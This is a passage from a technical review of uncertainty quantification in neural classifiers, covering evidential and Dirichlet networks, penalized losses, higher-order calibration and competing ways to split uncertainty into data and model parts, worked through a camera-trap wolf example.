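- **Nearly the same precision for every input.** If the total variances of right and wrong predictions overlap almost completely, the spread is of no use for abstaining. Precision stuck at the number of classes means that the network finds no evidence at all, perhaps because the penalty is too strong or ReLU has cut off the gradient.
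- **Higher mutual information on ambiguous known inputs than on unfamiliar ones.** In a Prior Network, parameters below one on the ambiguous inputs point to the forward divergence.
- **A distilled network that is confident where its ensemble disagrees.** Comparing the two on pictures that neither saw in training reveals this, whereas the training pictures can hide it.

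## Whether the learned spread reflects lack of knowledge

A Dirichlet network can appear to train normally and still output a precision unrelated to how much data supports its prediction. Fitting a Dirichlet in the usual statistical way requires a sample of probability vectors, but each picture comes with only a single label. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that no such sample can exist for a single input, because its true class probabilities are fixed. If 50% of pictures as blurred as input A show wolves, 30% dogs and 20% foxes, those probabilities are a single point in the simplex. Any spread around that point describes the learner's lack of knowledge, and the data contain no correct value for that spread.

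Ordinary classifiers have a milder version of this problem, since nearly every picture occurs only once. They handle it by treating similar pictures as repetitions, and cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Researchers designed Dirichlet networks in the hope that a suitable loss would likewise be lowest on average when the whole predicted second-order distribution is the true one.

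### Losses without a penalty

A loss that depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, such as ordinary cross-entropy, does not determine the precision. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that the best parameters for such a loss are never unique. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples of a two-class problem, varying only the starting weights, and the average parameters differed widely between runs. Two teams using the same data and code could therefore report very different model uncertainty.

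Expected cross-entropy, which averages the loss over all vectors in the Dirichlet, has the opposite problem, because spreading the Dirichlet out around a fixed mean never lowers the average loss. For pictures like A and a Dirichlet with the right mean, the average loss is 1.137 at a precision of 10 and 1.040 at a precision of 100, and it approaches 1.030 as the precision goes to infinity. The same is true of any convex loss, since the loss of the average vector is at most the average loss of the individual vectors (Jensen's inequality).

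Bengs and colleagues compare this to a similar mistake in learning the class probabilities themselves. A classifier that named an animal by drawing at random from its class probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would be wrong on 62% of pictures like A, whereas always naming the wolf would be wrong on only 50%. Training to minimize this error rate would push the wolf's probability to one, even though half of the pictures show something else.

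For a coin, the second-order distribution that minimizes expected cross-entropy puts all its mass on the observed frequency of heads, whether the coin has been tossed three times or three million times. Real training never quite reaches that distribution. In the runs by Jürgens and colleagues, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the precision depended partly on when training stopped.

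### With a penalty, the precision becomes a setting

Evidential losses usually add a penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet. With expected cross-entropy, the loss for a predicted distribution Q and a label y is

E[−ln μy] + λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)),

where the weight λ is a number that the designer chooses. The best Q has an exact formula. Let p be the true class probabilities at some input, and let q be the density of Q. Because the flat density is constant, the KL term equals E[ln q(μ)] plus a constant. Averaging the loss over the labels and dividing by λ gives

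E[ln q(μ) − (p1/λ) ln μ1 − … − (pK/λ) ln μK] + constant.

The subtracted terms are the logarithm of μ1^(p1/λ) · … · μK^(pK/λ), which is the density of a Dirichlet, up to a constant factor. The whole expression is therefore the KL divergence of Q from that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

αk = 1 + pk/λ.

The precision is K + 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the precision is 13, and the result for A is Dir(6, 4, 3), which has a mutual information of 0.073 nats.

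The formula does not include the number of training examples. Someone who starts from Dir(1, 1, 1) and counts n labels for pictures like A reaches a distribution with precision 3 + n. After ten labels in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, that distribution is Dir(6, 4, 3), the same as the network's target. After a thousand labels in the same ratio, its precision is 1,003 and its mutual information has fallen to 0.001, but the network's target is still Dir(6, 4, 3).

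Bayesian updating uses the prior once for all n labels of an input, but the loss adds a copy of the penalty for every training example, so the penalty's total weight grows with the data. Setting λ to 1/n would make the n copies count as one, as in Bayesian updating. But n differs between inputs. If the training set has a thousand pictures like A and three like B, no single λ suits both. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink as the data set grows, but object that the uncertainty would still be controlled externally.

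The setting also affects the supposed data uncertainty. The table shows the best Dirichlet for A, and the last column shows the expected entropy for a clear picture whose label is always wolf.

| λ | Best Dirichlet for A | Mutual information, A | Expected entropy, A | Expected entropy, clear wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.3, 1.2) | 0.210 | 0.884 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | (6, 4, 3) | 0.073 | 0.985 | 0.471 |
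| 0.01 | (51, 31, 21) | 0.010 | 1.024 | 0.101 |
| True class probabilities known | – | 0 | 1.030 | 0 |

With λ = 0.1, the network assigns 0.471 nats of data uncertainty to a picture that has none, and more training data would not correct this.

### How far the result reaches

Dir(51, 31, 21), the result for λ = 0.01, is also the effective target for A in a Prior Network with the reversed divergence. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) explains this match by showing that, apart from the term for outside data, the reversed loss of Prior Networks, the loss of Posterior Networks and the penalized loss above have the same minimum, although their designers derived them from different principles. The sharpness of a Prior Network's targets is equivalent to 1/λ. Posterior Networks use a λ of 0.00001, which corresponds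 to a precision of about 100,000, although their density model restricts which values the network can output.

Shen and colleagues also cover a squared-error loss. The distribution that minimizes it has no equally simple formula, but it too is the same for every sample size. This is true of any loss averaged over training examples, because five wolves, three dogs and two foxes give the same average as 500, 300 and 200, so the same distribution minimizes the loss in both cases.

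They tested this on real images by training several kinds of Dirichlet network on growing amounts of data. Test accuracy rose, but mutual information hardly changed. When they varied λ instead, expected entropy changed.

Earlier theory had reached a similar conclusion, but with some errors. Bengs and colleagues required that the learner's uncertainty shrink on average as data accumulate and vanish in the limit. They offered proofs that penalized losses fail if λ is too large or too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs set the differential entropy of a single point to zero, when it is minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small values no longer follows, but the claim about large values becomes stronger, because the uncertainty never vanishes with any fixed positive λ.

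The simulations in the 2022 paper don't show the constant precision either. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000. These figures fit a penalty applied once to the whole series of tosses, as in Bayesian updating, rather than once per toss.

The formula applies to a sufficiently flexible network at its optimum, on inputs like those in the training data, so it gives no value for a picture such as B, whose coat rarely appears in that data. B's precision may well be lower than A's, but that depends on how the network extrapolates, which the loss does not control.

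### Why no loss on labels is enough

A better loss might still exist. The standard loss for ordinary probabilities is a strictly proper scoring rule, which forecasters minimize in expectation only by reporting the probabilities they believe. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether second-order distributions have an equivalent.

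No loss that compares a second-order distribution with single labels can make honest reporting strictly best for every forecaster. Suppose one forecaster's belief about a picture is Dir(50, 30, 20) and another's is Dir(1.5, 0.9, 0.6). Both assign probability 0.5 to a wolf, 0.3 to a dog and 0.2 to a fox, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If Dir(50, 30, 20) were strictly the best report for the first forecaster, it would also be strictly the best for the second, who doesn't believe it.

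The theorem in the 2023 paper goes further and rules out, under either of two sets of conditions, even losses for which an honest report ties for best. The part about the first set seems too strong, because squared error on the mean with two classes satisfies those conditions and an honest report still ties for best. However, every other report with the same mean also ties, so the tie doesn't help a model learn the spread.

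Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a distribution over class probabilities has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the reported uncertainty. Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers only losses that compare the prediction with labels. Distillation compares the prediction with probability vectors from other networks, so its loss can determine the spread as well as the mean. This leaves the question of whether the spread of those networks' predictions reflects lack of knowledge.

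### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues propose comparing the learned spread with a reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions for a given input that would result from repeatedly collecting a new training set of the same size and training an ordinary network on it. It shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. They don't regard it as the only correct measure of model uncertainty, since it changes with the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. But the distribution learned by a Dirichlet network with matching choices should be close to it.

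In practice, nobody can draw new training sets at will, so they used an artificial problem. The input x was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. For the reference, they drew 100 training sets, each with 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, and trained a small network on each. They compared the middle 95% of these networks' predictions with the middle 95% of the distributions from second-order networks of the same size.

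- Expected cross-entropy without a penalty gave very narrow intervals, close to a single point.
- With λ = 0.01, the intervals were wider but still far from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data.
- With cross-entropy on the mean, the intervals were wider in the run they show, but another run on the same data could look very different.

The formula shows why the penalty doesn't help much. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the precision is 102 for any sample size. Where the true probability is 0.7, the interval should therefore extend about 0.09 to either side whether there are 100 examples or 1,000, even though sampling error shrinks with more examples. Jürgens and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and the distance to the reference stayed fairly large, both where there were data and where there were none.

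They describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set. Their theorem about penalized losses is weaker than this phrase may suggest, because it proves only that the network misses the reference for some λ and some input. The experiment and the formula for α provide stronger evidence.

### Why the scores may still rank inputs well

A Dirichlet network can still be useful for spotting strange pictures. Jürgens and colleagues note that this task only requires B to score higher than A, by any amount. They suspect that the scores behave like estimates of how densely the training data lie around an input, but think this needs more research.

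Shen and colleagues offer a related explanation. An existing method for detecting unfamiliar inputs trains an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated scores zk is large on known inputs and small on outside data. The energy is minus the logarithm of this sum. In a Dirichlet network with αk = exp(zk), the sum is the precision, so Dirichlet training does almost the same thing. On this view, the Dirichlet is a convenient notation for a detector, and its precision is a detection score that need not measure knowledge.

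Two of their experiments support this. They replaced the reversed KL divergence with the squared error between the logarithms of the parameters and of their targets, and the networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. They also varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always worked better. A smaller λ sets a higher target precision for known images, which allows a larger gap in precision between known and unfamiliar images. If the precision measured knowledge, the right λ would depend on how many examples support each prediction.

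The ranking can also fail. Removing batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, improved a Prior Network's detection, which suggests that results depend on architectural details. In a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional latent space, the density model correctly assigned high uncertainty to empty regions, but the encoder placed unfamiliar images among the familiar ones.

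### Putting resampling back

Shen and colleagues trace the trouble to the use of a single trained network. Model uncertainty is supposed to describe how the prediction could have turned out differently, and one network contains no record of that. They therefore build the variation in before distillation:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each with 80% of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary network on each subset.
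3. Distil the 100 networks into one Dirichlet network, using the likelihood of their separate predictions.

The distilled network's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, as it should. This is its clearest difference from the networks trained with penalized losses. In the CIFAR-10 detection tests, its average AUROC was only about half a point higher than that of the best network trained without resampling, although the lead was larger on CIFAR-100. A good detection score therefore can't show whether mutual information reflects the amount of data.

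The absolute values may still be inaccurate. Subsets with 80% of the examples overlap heavily, so for a simple class frequency, their estimates have only a quarter of the variance that estimates from fresh, full-sized data sets would have. Different starting weights can add to the spread, so the net error for neural networks is hard to predict. The method also requires training the 100 networks first.

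### Two biologists per picture

Another solution is to collect more labels for the same input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every such scan may be ambiguous, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One label per scan gives an even mix in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

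A single input has only one true vector of class probabilities, so it has no true distribution of vectors to compare with a model's second-order distribution. Higher-order calibration therefore groups all inputs to which the model assigns the same second-order distribution. The model is higher-order calibrated if, for every group, that distribution equals the distribution of true vectors in the group. Expected entropy then equals the average entropy of those vectors, and mutual information equals their average KL divergence from the group's mean vector. These equalities require no assumption about how the data are generated.

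In the camera-trap example, two labels per picture are enough to check the spread. The chance that two independent labels agree is the average of μ1² + μ2² + μ3², which equals the same sum for the mean vector plus the total variance. For a mean of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the sum of squares is 0.38. The five networks have a total variance of 0.0015 on A and 0.158 on B. If these spreads were right, two biologists would agree on about 38% of the pictures in A's group and 54% of those in B's. With a thousand pictures per group, sampling error is under two percentage points, so the team could tell whether B's spread is about right.

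The entropy split requires more than two labels per input, because two labels determine only the means and variances of the class probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker version of calibration for k labels per input and prove that it approaches full calibration at a rate of 1/√k. They also show how to correct an existing classifier after training, by grouping inputs with similar predictions and estimating the mixture in each group. But the number of examples needed grows like K^k, where K is the number of classes. Three classes and ten labels per input give 59,049 possible label sequences. They applied the approach to image classification and report useful splits.

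Model uncertainty in this guarantee means how much the true vectors vary among inputs that get the same output. A model that output the distribution of true vectors over the whole survey for every picture would be perfectly calibrated in this sense but useless for picking out B. The guarantee also holds only for the kind of pictures used in the check, so it doesn't extend to a coat that nobody has labelled. The labels must be independent too, which they may not be if both biologists learned from the same field guide. In some fields, repeated labels are impossible. A patient's illness, for example, has only one outcome, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help there.

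### Errors that all networks share

Resampling measures how much predictions vary, but networks can also agree and be wrong. Suppose that 70% of pictures like A really show wolves, 20% dogs and 10% foxes, while the five networks still cluster around (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For squared distance,

average squared error of the networks = squared error of their mean + total variance.

The squared error of the mean, or squared bias, is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. The total variance is 0.0015, one fortieth of that, and is the only part we can compute from the predictions. Someone relying on A's mutual information of 0.002 nats would think the class probabilities were almost exactly known.

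*Position* (2025) argues that this bias is as much a part of model uncertainty as the variance. It uses a similar decomposition for Bregman divergences, a broader family of errors that includes squared distance and KL divergence. The paper shows that the regularization commonly used to prevent overfitting can distort the uncertainty estimates considerably, even when the network is complex enough to represent the truth.

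The penalty toward the flat Dirichlet can cause this. With λ = 0.1, the best answer for the clear wolf is Dir(11, 1, 1), which gives the wolf a probability of 0.85 instead of 1. Retraining on new pictures would produce the same answer each time, so the reference distribution would not reveal the error if its networks shared this bias.

Most methods also capture only part of the variance. *Position* finds that different methods capture different parts, which makes their estimates hard to interpret or compare. Two such parts are the variance due to random seeds and the variance due to the choice of training examples, which Jain and Bates separated.

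Labels can reveal a shared bias that resampling can't detect. If the survey team checked a thousand new pictures like A and found about 700 wolves instead of 500, it would know that the networks' agreement was misleading. To do the same check for B, the team would first have to find more animals with that coat.

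## What expected entropy and mutual information do not measure

Even if the survey team's second-order distribution represented exactly as much knowledge as its labels support, expected entropy and mutual information could still be poor measures of data and model uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) argue that they are. Their examples use a coin of unknown bias and base-2 logarithms, so total uncertainty is at most 1 bit (0.693 nats).

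### Requirements for a measure of uncertainty

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that they think any such measures should have. None of the three uncertainties should ever be negative, and in addition:

- Model uncertainty is zero if the belief is a single probability vector.
- Model and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief, which stands for complete ignorance.
- Spreading a belief out around the same mean increases model and total uncertainty. A weaker version only rules out a decrease.
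- Moving a belief towards the centre of the simplex without changing its shape increases data and total uncertainty, again with a weaker version.
- Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves model uncertainty the same.

The table gives the entropy split, in bits, for five beliefs about the probability of heads.

| Belief | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, uniformly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
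| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7, uniformly | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| 0.45 to 0.85, uniformly | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 to 1, uniformly | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.068 |

A uniform belief over a coin's bias, which is a flat Dirichlet, has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. The belief that the coin always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely, has the maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues think the first belief should score higher, because someone with the second has ruled out every coin that can land on both sides. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. They also object that total uncertainty is the same for both beliefs, because their means are equal.

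However, no measure can have all the properties on the list, because two of them conflict. Model uncertainty is supposed to be highest for the uniform belief, and also to increase whenever a belief is spread out without changing its mean. But we can spread out the uniform belief in this way by replacing each bias with a coin that always lands one way, so that a bias of 0.7 becomes certain heads with probability 0.7 and certain tails with probability 0.3. The result is the belief that the bias is either 0 or 1, which by the second property must have more model uncertainty than the uniform belief. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) therefore revised the list in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. They argue that model uncertainty should be highest when each possible distribution puts all its probability on one class and all classes are equally likely, a property that mutual information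 has.

Mutual information can't fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. KL divergence from a fixed mean is a convex function of the probability vector, so by Jensen's inequality, random movement around each vector can't lower the average divergence. Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fall, but the supposed counterexample compares an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief. The two have different means, and mutual information still rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Wimmer, corrected the mistake in a paper on variance also called *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*.

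The objection about moving a belief is correct, because the last three beliefs in the table all have a width of 0.4 but differ in mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues exaggerate the difference between the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85. They give 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the true values are 0.039 and 0.043. Sale, Hofman and colleagues use the range 0.6 to 1 instead, where the increase is clear. They find this increase counterintuitive because uncertainty should, if anything, decrease towards the edge.

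Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as equal knowledge. A two-class Dirichlet with the same variance as these beliefs has a precision of about 18 if its mean is 0.5, but only 11 if its mean is 0.8. It therefore takes fewer observations to reach a given width near the edge, so someone with the belief 0.6 to 1 arguably knows less than someone with the belief 0.3 to 0.7. Dir(50, 50) and Dir(90, 10) both have a precision equivalent to 100 observations and a mutual information of about 0.007 bits, although the first has 2.8 times the variance of the second. Mutual information roughly follows the amount of evidence rather than the width of the belief, which variance measures.

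### Eight wolves out of eight

A more practical problem is that expected entropy includes some model uncertainty. Suppose the survey team only wants to know whether a picture shows a wolf. It starts with a uniform belief about the fraction of pictures of a certain kind that show one, labels eight of them, and finds eight wolves. Adding the counts gives Dir(9, 1), or Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9. Total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, made up of 0.41 bits of expected entropy and 0.06 bits of mutual information.

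But pictures of this kind may always show wolves. If so, the true data uncertainty is zero, and more labels would eventually remove all 0.47 bits, including the 87% attributed to data uncertainty.

Observing more wolves doesn't correct the proportions. After n wolves in a row, expected entropy in nats is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n + 1)) / (n + 2). The table gives this value in bits.

| Wolves in a row | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Share counted as data uncertainty |
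|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 98 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.006 | 92% |

The error shrinks in absolute terms, but the share gets steadily worse.

The figure of 0.41 bits is still right as an average. If there are many kinds of pictures, with wolf frequencies spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then the kinds that yield eight wolves in eight labels have an average entropy of 0.41 bits. Some of them always show wolves, and others do so only 80% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues accept such averaging if the team knows that the frequencies are distributed this way. If the uniform belief only stands for not knowing, then before seeing any labels the team could say only that the true data uncertainty lies between 0 and 1 bit. Reporting the expected entropy of 0.72 bits would suggest knowledge the team doesn't have.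 Expected entropy isn't a bound on the true value either. If only half the pictures of this kind show wolves and the team got eight in a row by chance, the true value is 1 bit.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting belief. A team that expected nearly pure classes might start from Dir(0.1, 0.1). After eight wolves, its total uncertainty would be 0.095 bits and its expected entropy 0.062 bits, or 65% of that total.

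### The dispute over adding the two parts

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether data and model uncertainty should add up to the total. For a coin of unknown bias, they argue, ideal measures of total and model uncertainty would both be at their maximum before any labels arrive. If the two measures have the same scale, their difference is zero, so additivity would make the data uncertainty zero even if the coin is fair. As labels accumulate, model uncertainty vanishes and the difference rises towards the true data uncertainty, but until then it is only a lower bound on it. Someone who doesn't know the coin's bias also doesn't know how random the coin is, so in a sense the model uncertainty already includes the data uncertainty.

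This argument shows that a split of uncertainty cannot at once be additive, use a common scale and assign maximal model uncertainty to the uniform belief. The entropy identity remains consistent because it lacks the third property, since the mutual information of the uniform belief is 0.28 bits and not 1.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, defend additivity by defining uncertainty as unavoidable loss. Total uncertainty is the lowest average loss achievable by someone who knows only the second-order distribution. Data uncertainty is the average loss that would remain if they learned the true class probabilities before predicting, and model uncertainty is the amount by which learning them would reduce the loss. The two parts add up to the total by definition, and with logarithmic loss they are expected entropy and mutual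 information. The definition is coherent, but it doesn't solve the problem in the eight wolves example, because data uncertainty is still an average over all the class probabilities the team considers possible.

### Ten networks and growing training sets

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether these problems matter in practice by training ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the ensembles with ten draws from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a single trained network. They predicted that mutual information would fall and expected entropy would rise towards a constant as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. The values below are averages over the test images, scaled so that the maximum total uncertainty is 1.

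| Data set and method | Training data used | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble | 1% | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| | 100% | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, Laplace | 1% | 0.775 | 0.009 | 0.766 |
| | 100% | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 1% | 0.943 | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| | 2% | 0.775 | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| | 100% | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
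| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 1% | 0.851 | 0.636 | 0.214 |
| | 100% | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.028 |

Expected entropy fell in three of the four cases. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, it fell from 0.710 to 0.048, although the test images, and therefore their true data uncertainty, stayed the same. This ensemble's mutual information rose at first, when the training data increased from 1% to 2%.

The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closest to what Wimmer and colleagues had expected. But its expected entropy of 0.009 at 1% means that nearly every draw put almost all its probability on one class, and the high total means that the class differed between draws. This resembles the belief that the coin always lands the same way, which they had said was too well informed to deserve such a high score.

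Wimmer and colleagues also reduced the resolution of the images, which should mainly add data uncertainty. On MNIST at 5% resolution, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation had fairly similar total uncertainty, 0.77 and 0.85, but expected entropy made up 99% of the first and only 44% of the second. Between 10% and 5% resolution, the Laplace approximation's expected entropy fell slightly, from 0.386 to 0.380. The ensemble's mutual information stayed close to zero, although they had expected some increase because the classes become harder to separate. The low value may well be right, because an ensemble trained on tens of thousands of images can learn quite precisely how often an image of a few grey squares is a 3 or an 8.

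Other tests also gave different results for different models. When four classes in an artificial data set overlapped more, expected entropy rose for an ensemble of small networks, but mutual information hardly changed. Both rose for a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees. Allowing deeper trees lowered the forest's expected entropy considerably but changed its accuracy relatively little. In another test, networks trained to classify rectangles were given images of polygons. The extra uncertainty appeared almost entirely in mutual information with the Laplace approximation, but was divided between mutual information and expected entropy with the ensemble.

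The second-order distributions in these experiments are approximations, so it is hard to say how much of the odd behaviour comes from the measures. The CIFAR-10 networks had about 64 million parameters, and the smallest training set had only a few hundred images. If each network's predictions are nearly uniform because it has learned very little, their average entropy will be high. But a perfect Bayesian learner shows the same pattern, since expected entropy also fell steadily in the wolf example.

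### What mutual information does measure

Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. If a coin always lands on the same side, and either side is equally likely, one toss reveals its bias completely and gives 1 bit of information. If every possible bias is equally likely, one toss gives 0.28 bits on average. Mutual information measures how much the learner should expect to learn from the next label, which isn't greatest when the learner knows nothing.

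Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the fault lies in the question. Researchers use the two words for several quantities at once, such as the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the uncertainty that a model would keep after unlimited training. The paper starts instead from a decision and a loss. If ℓ(a, z) is the loss from action a when the truth is z, the uncertainty of a belief p is the expected loss of the best action:

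h(p) = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p.

With squared error, h is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is how much h would fall, on average, after new data arrive. This depends on which data arrive and how the learner updates, so the survey team's reducible uncertainty is defined only once the team specifies which pictures it will label and how it will retrain.

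Mutual information can be read as a rough estimate of how far total uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. In the wolf example, the estimate is 0.06 bits, but total uncertainty would fall by 0.47 bits if these pictures always show wolves. Mutual information also estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the parameters. If that label is certain to be another wolf, the belief changes from Beta(9, 1) to Beta(10, 1), and its differential entropy falls by 0.14 bits. The estimate is therefore 0.41 bits too low for unlimited data, but only 0.08 bits too low for the next label.

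Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with two simple models that allow exact Bayesian updating. They suggest this is why BALD works in active learning, where only the next few labels matter. In their experiments, BALD chose more useful inputs than total uncertainty did, even though total uncertainty tended to estimate the long-run reduction better.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, also derive uncertainty measures from a model and a loss instead of from axioms. They draw labels from the model's predictions and score the true class probabilities p on those labels. With logarithmic loss, the average score is the sum of expected entropy, mutual information and a third term, KL(μ̄ ‖ p), which they call grounding. Suppose again that 70% of pictures like A show wolves, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. The grounding term for A is then 0.092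 nats, about forty times its mutual information, and the team can't compute it without knowing p.

### Replacing the logarithmic loss

Users who don't care about logarithmic loss can choose another one. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, do this for whole probability vectors. If L(q, μ) is the average loss from predicting q when the labels follow μ, then

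total = E[L(μ̄, μ)]

data = E[L(μ, μ)]

model = total − data.

| Loss | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | H(μ̄) | E[H(μ)] | E[KL(μ ‖ μ̄)] |
| Squared error | 1 − Σ μ̄k² | E[1 − Σ μk²] | sum of the variances of the μk |
| Zero-one | 1 − max μ̄k | E[1 − max μk] | E[max μk − μc], where c is the top class of μ̄ |

Squared error gives the total variance introduced earlier. Shifting a belief without changing its shape doesn't change its variance, so total variance meets the requirement that mutual information fails, but it is less closely connected to the amount of evidence.

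Uncertainty can also be split by class. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) do this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, using either variance or entropy. In their example of a scan from a patient with tumours, model uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more scans of those two diseases. The entropy version still changes when the distribution over class probabilities shifts.

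Zero-one loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so model uncertainty measured with it includes only disagreement that affects the answer. Two networks that give "wolf" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 have zero model uncertainty under this loss, because both would answer "wolf". This suits a team that only needs to name the animal, but it ignores the large difference between the two probabilities.

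An earlier paper, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024), compares the vectors with one another instead of with their average. With logarithmic loss, model uncertainty becomes the mean KL divergence between two vectors drawn independently from the second-order distribution. Adding expected entropy gives a total that depends on the spread as well as the mean, which answers one of the original objections. However, model uncertainty then has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if one network assigns zero probability to a class to which another assigns a positive probability.

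### Distances and sets

Sale, Bengs and colleagues measure how far a second-order distribution is from one without the uncertainty in question. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. For classes, total and data uncertainty then have the same formulas as with zero-one loss, but model uncertainty is

½ × minimum over q of E[|μ1 − q1| + … + |μK − qK|],

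where q is a single probability vector. This is the average distance from the best single summary of the belief. It doesn't change when the belief moves, but the parts no longer add up to the total. Spreading a belief out may also have no effect. For a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, model uncertainty is 0.3, and it is still 0.3 if the lower value splits evenly into 0.1 and 0.3.

A more radical alternative is to drop the weights and keep only a credal set, the set of probability vectors that the learner considers possible. The lowest entropy in the set can serve as data uncertainty, the highest as total uncertainty, and the difference between them as model uncertainty. For a coin about which nothing is known, the set contains every bias, so the entropies range from 0 to 1 bit and all the uncertainty is model uncertainty. For a coin known to be fair, model uncertainty is zero. Wimmer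 and colleagues wanted this behaviour at both extremes.

Another measure of model uncertainty for sets is the generalised Hartley measure. With two classes, it equals the width of the range in bits, so it is 0.4 for both 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) lists six criteria for measures on sets and notes that the Hartley measure meets them all, while the entropy gap fails one. But subtracting the Hartley measure from the highest entropy can give a data uncertainty lower than the entropy of any bias in the range. For the range 0.3 to 0.7, the highest entropy is 1 bit, so subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.6, but every bias in the range has an entropy of at least 0.88. Hofman and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory additive split for sets.

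The same trade-offs appear in regression. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures that meet a version of the requirements, but their total uncertainty can fall when a belief is spread out.

### The alternatives applied to A and B

The table gives these measures for the five networks' predictions. The set contains every weighted average of the five vectors. The logarithmic, pairwise and set measures are in nats.

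| Measure | A: total | A: data | A: model | B: total | B: data | B: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 1.030 | 1.027 | 0.002 | 1.030 | 0.800 | 0.230 |
| Squared error | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.002 | 0.620 | 0.462 | 0.158 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.160 |
| Pairwise divergence | 1.032 | 1.027 | 0.004 | 1.330 | 0.800 | 0.530 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.028 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.280 |
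| Entropy range of the set | 1.055 | 0.998 | 0.057 | 1.090 | 0.394 | 0.696 |

By every measure, B has at least ten times as much model uncertainty as A, so the team would send the same picture to the biologist whichever measure it used. The choice also made little difference when Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) tested how well ensembles trained on Fashion-MNIST could detect images of digits as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.895 with mutual information, 0.894 with its class-by-class version and 0.882 with variance.

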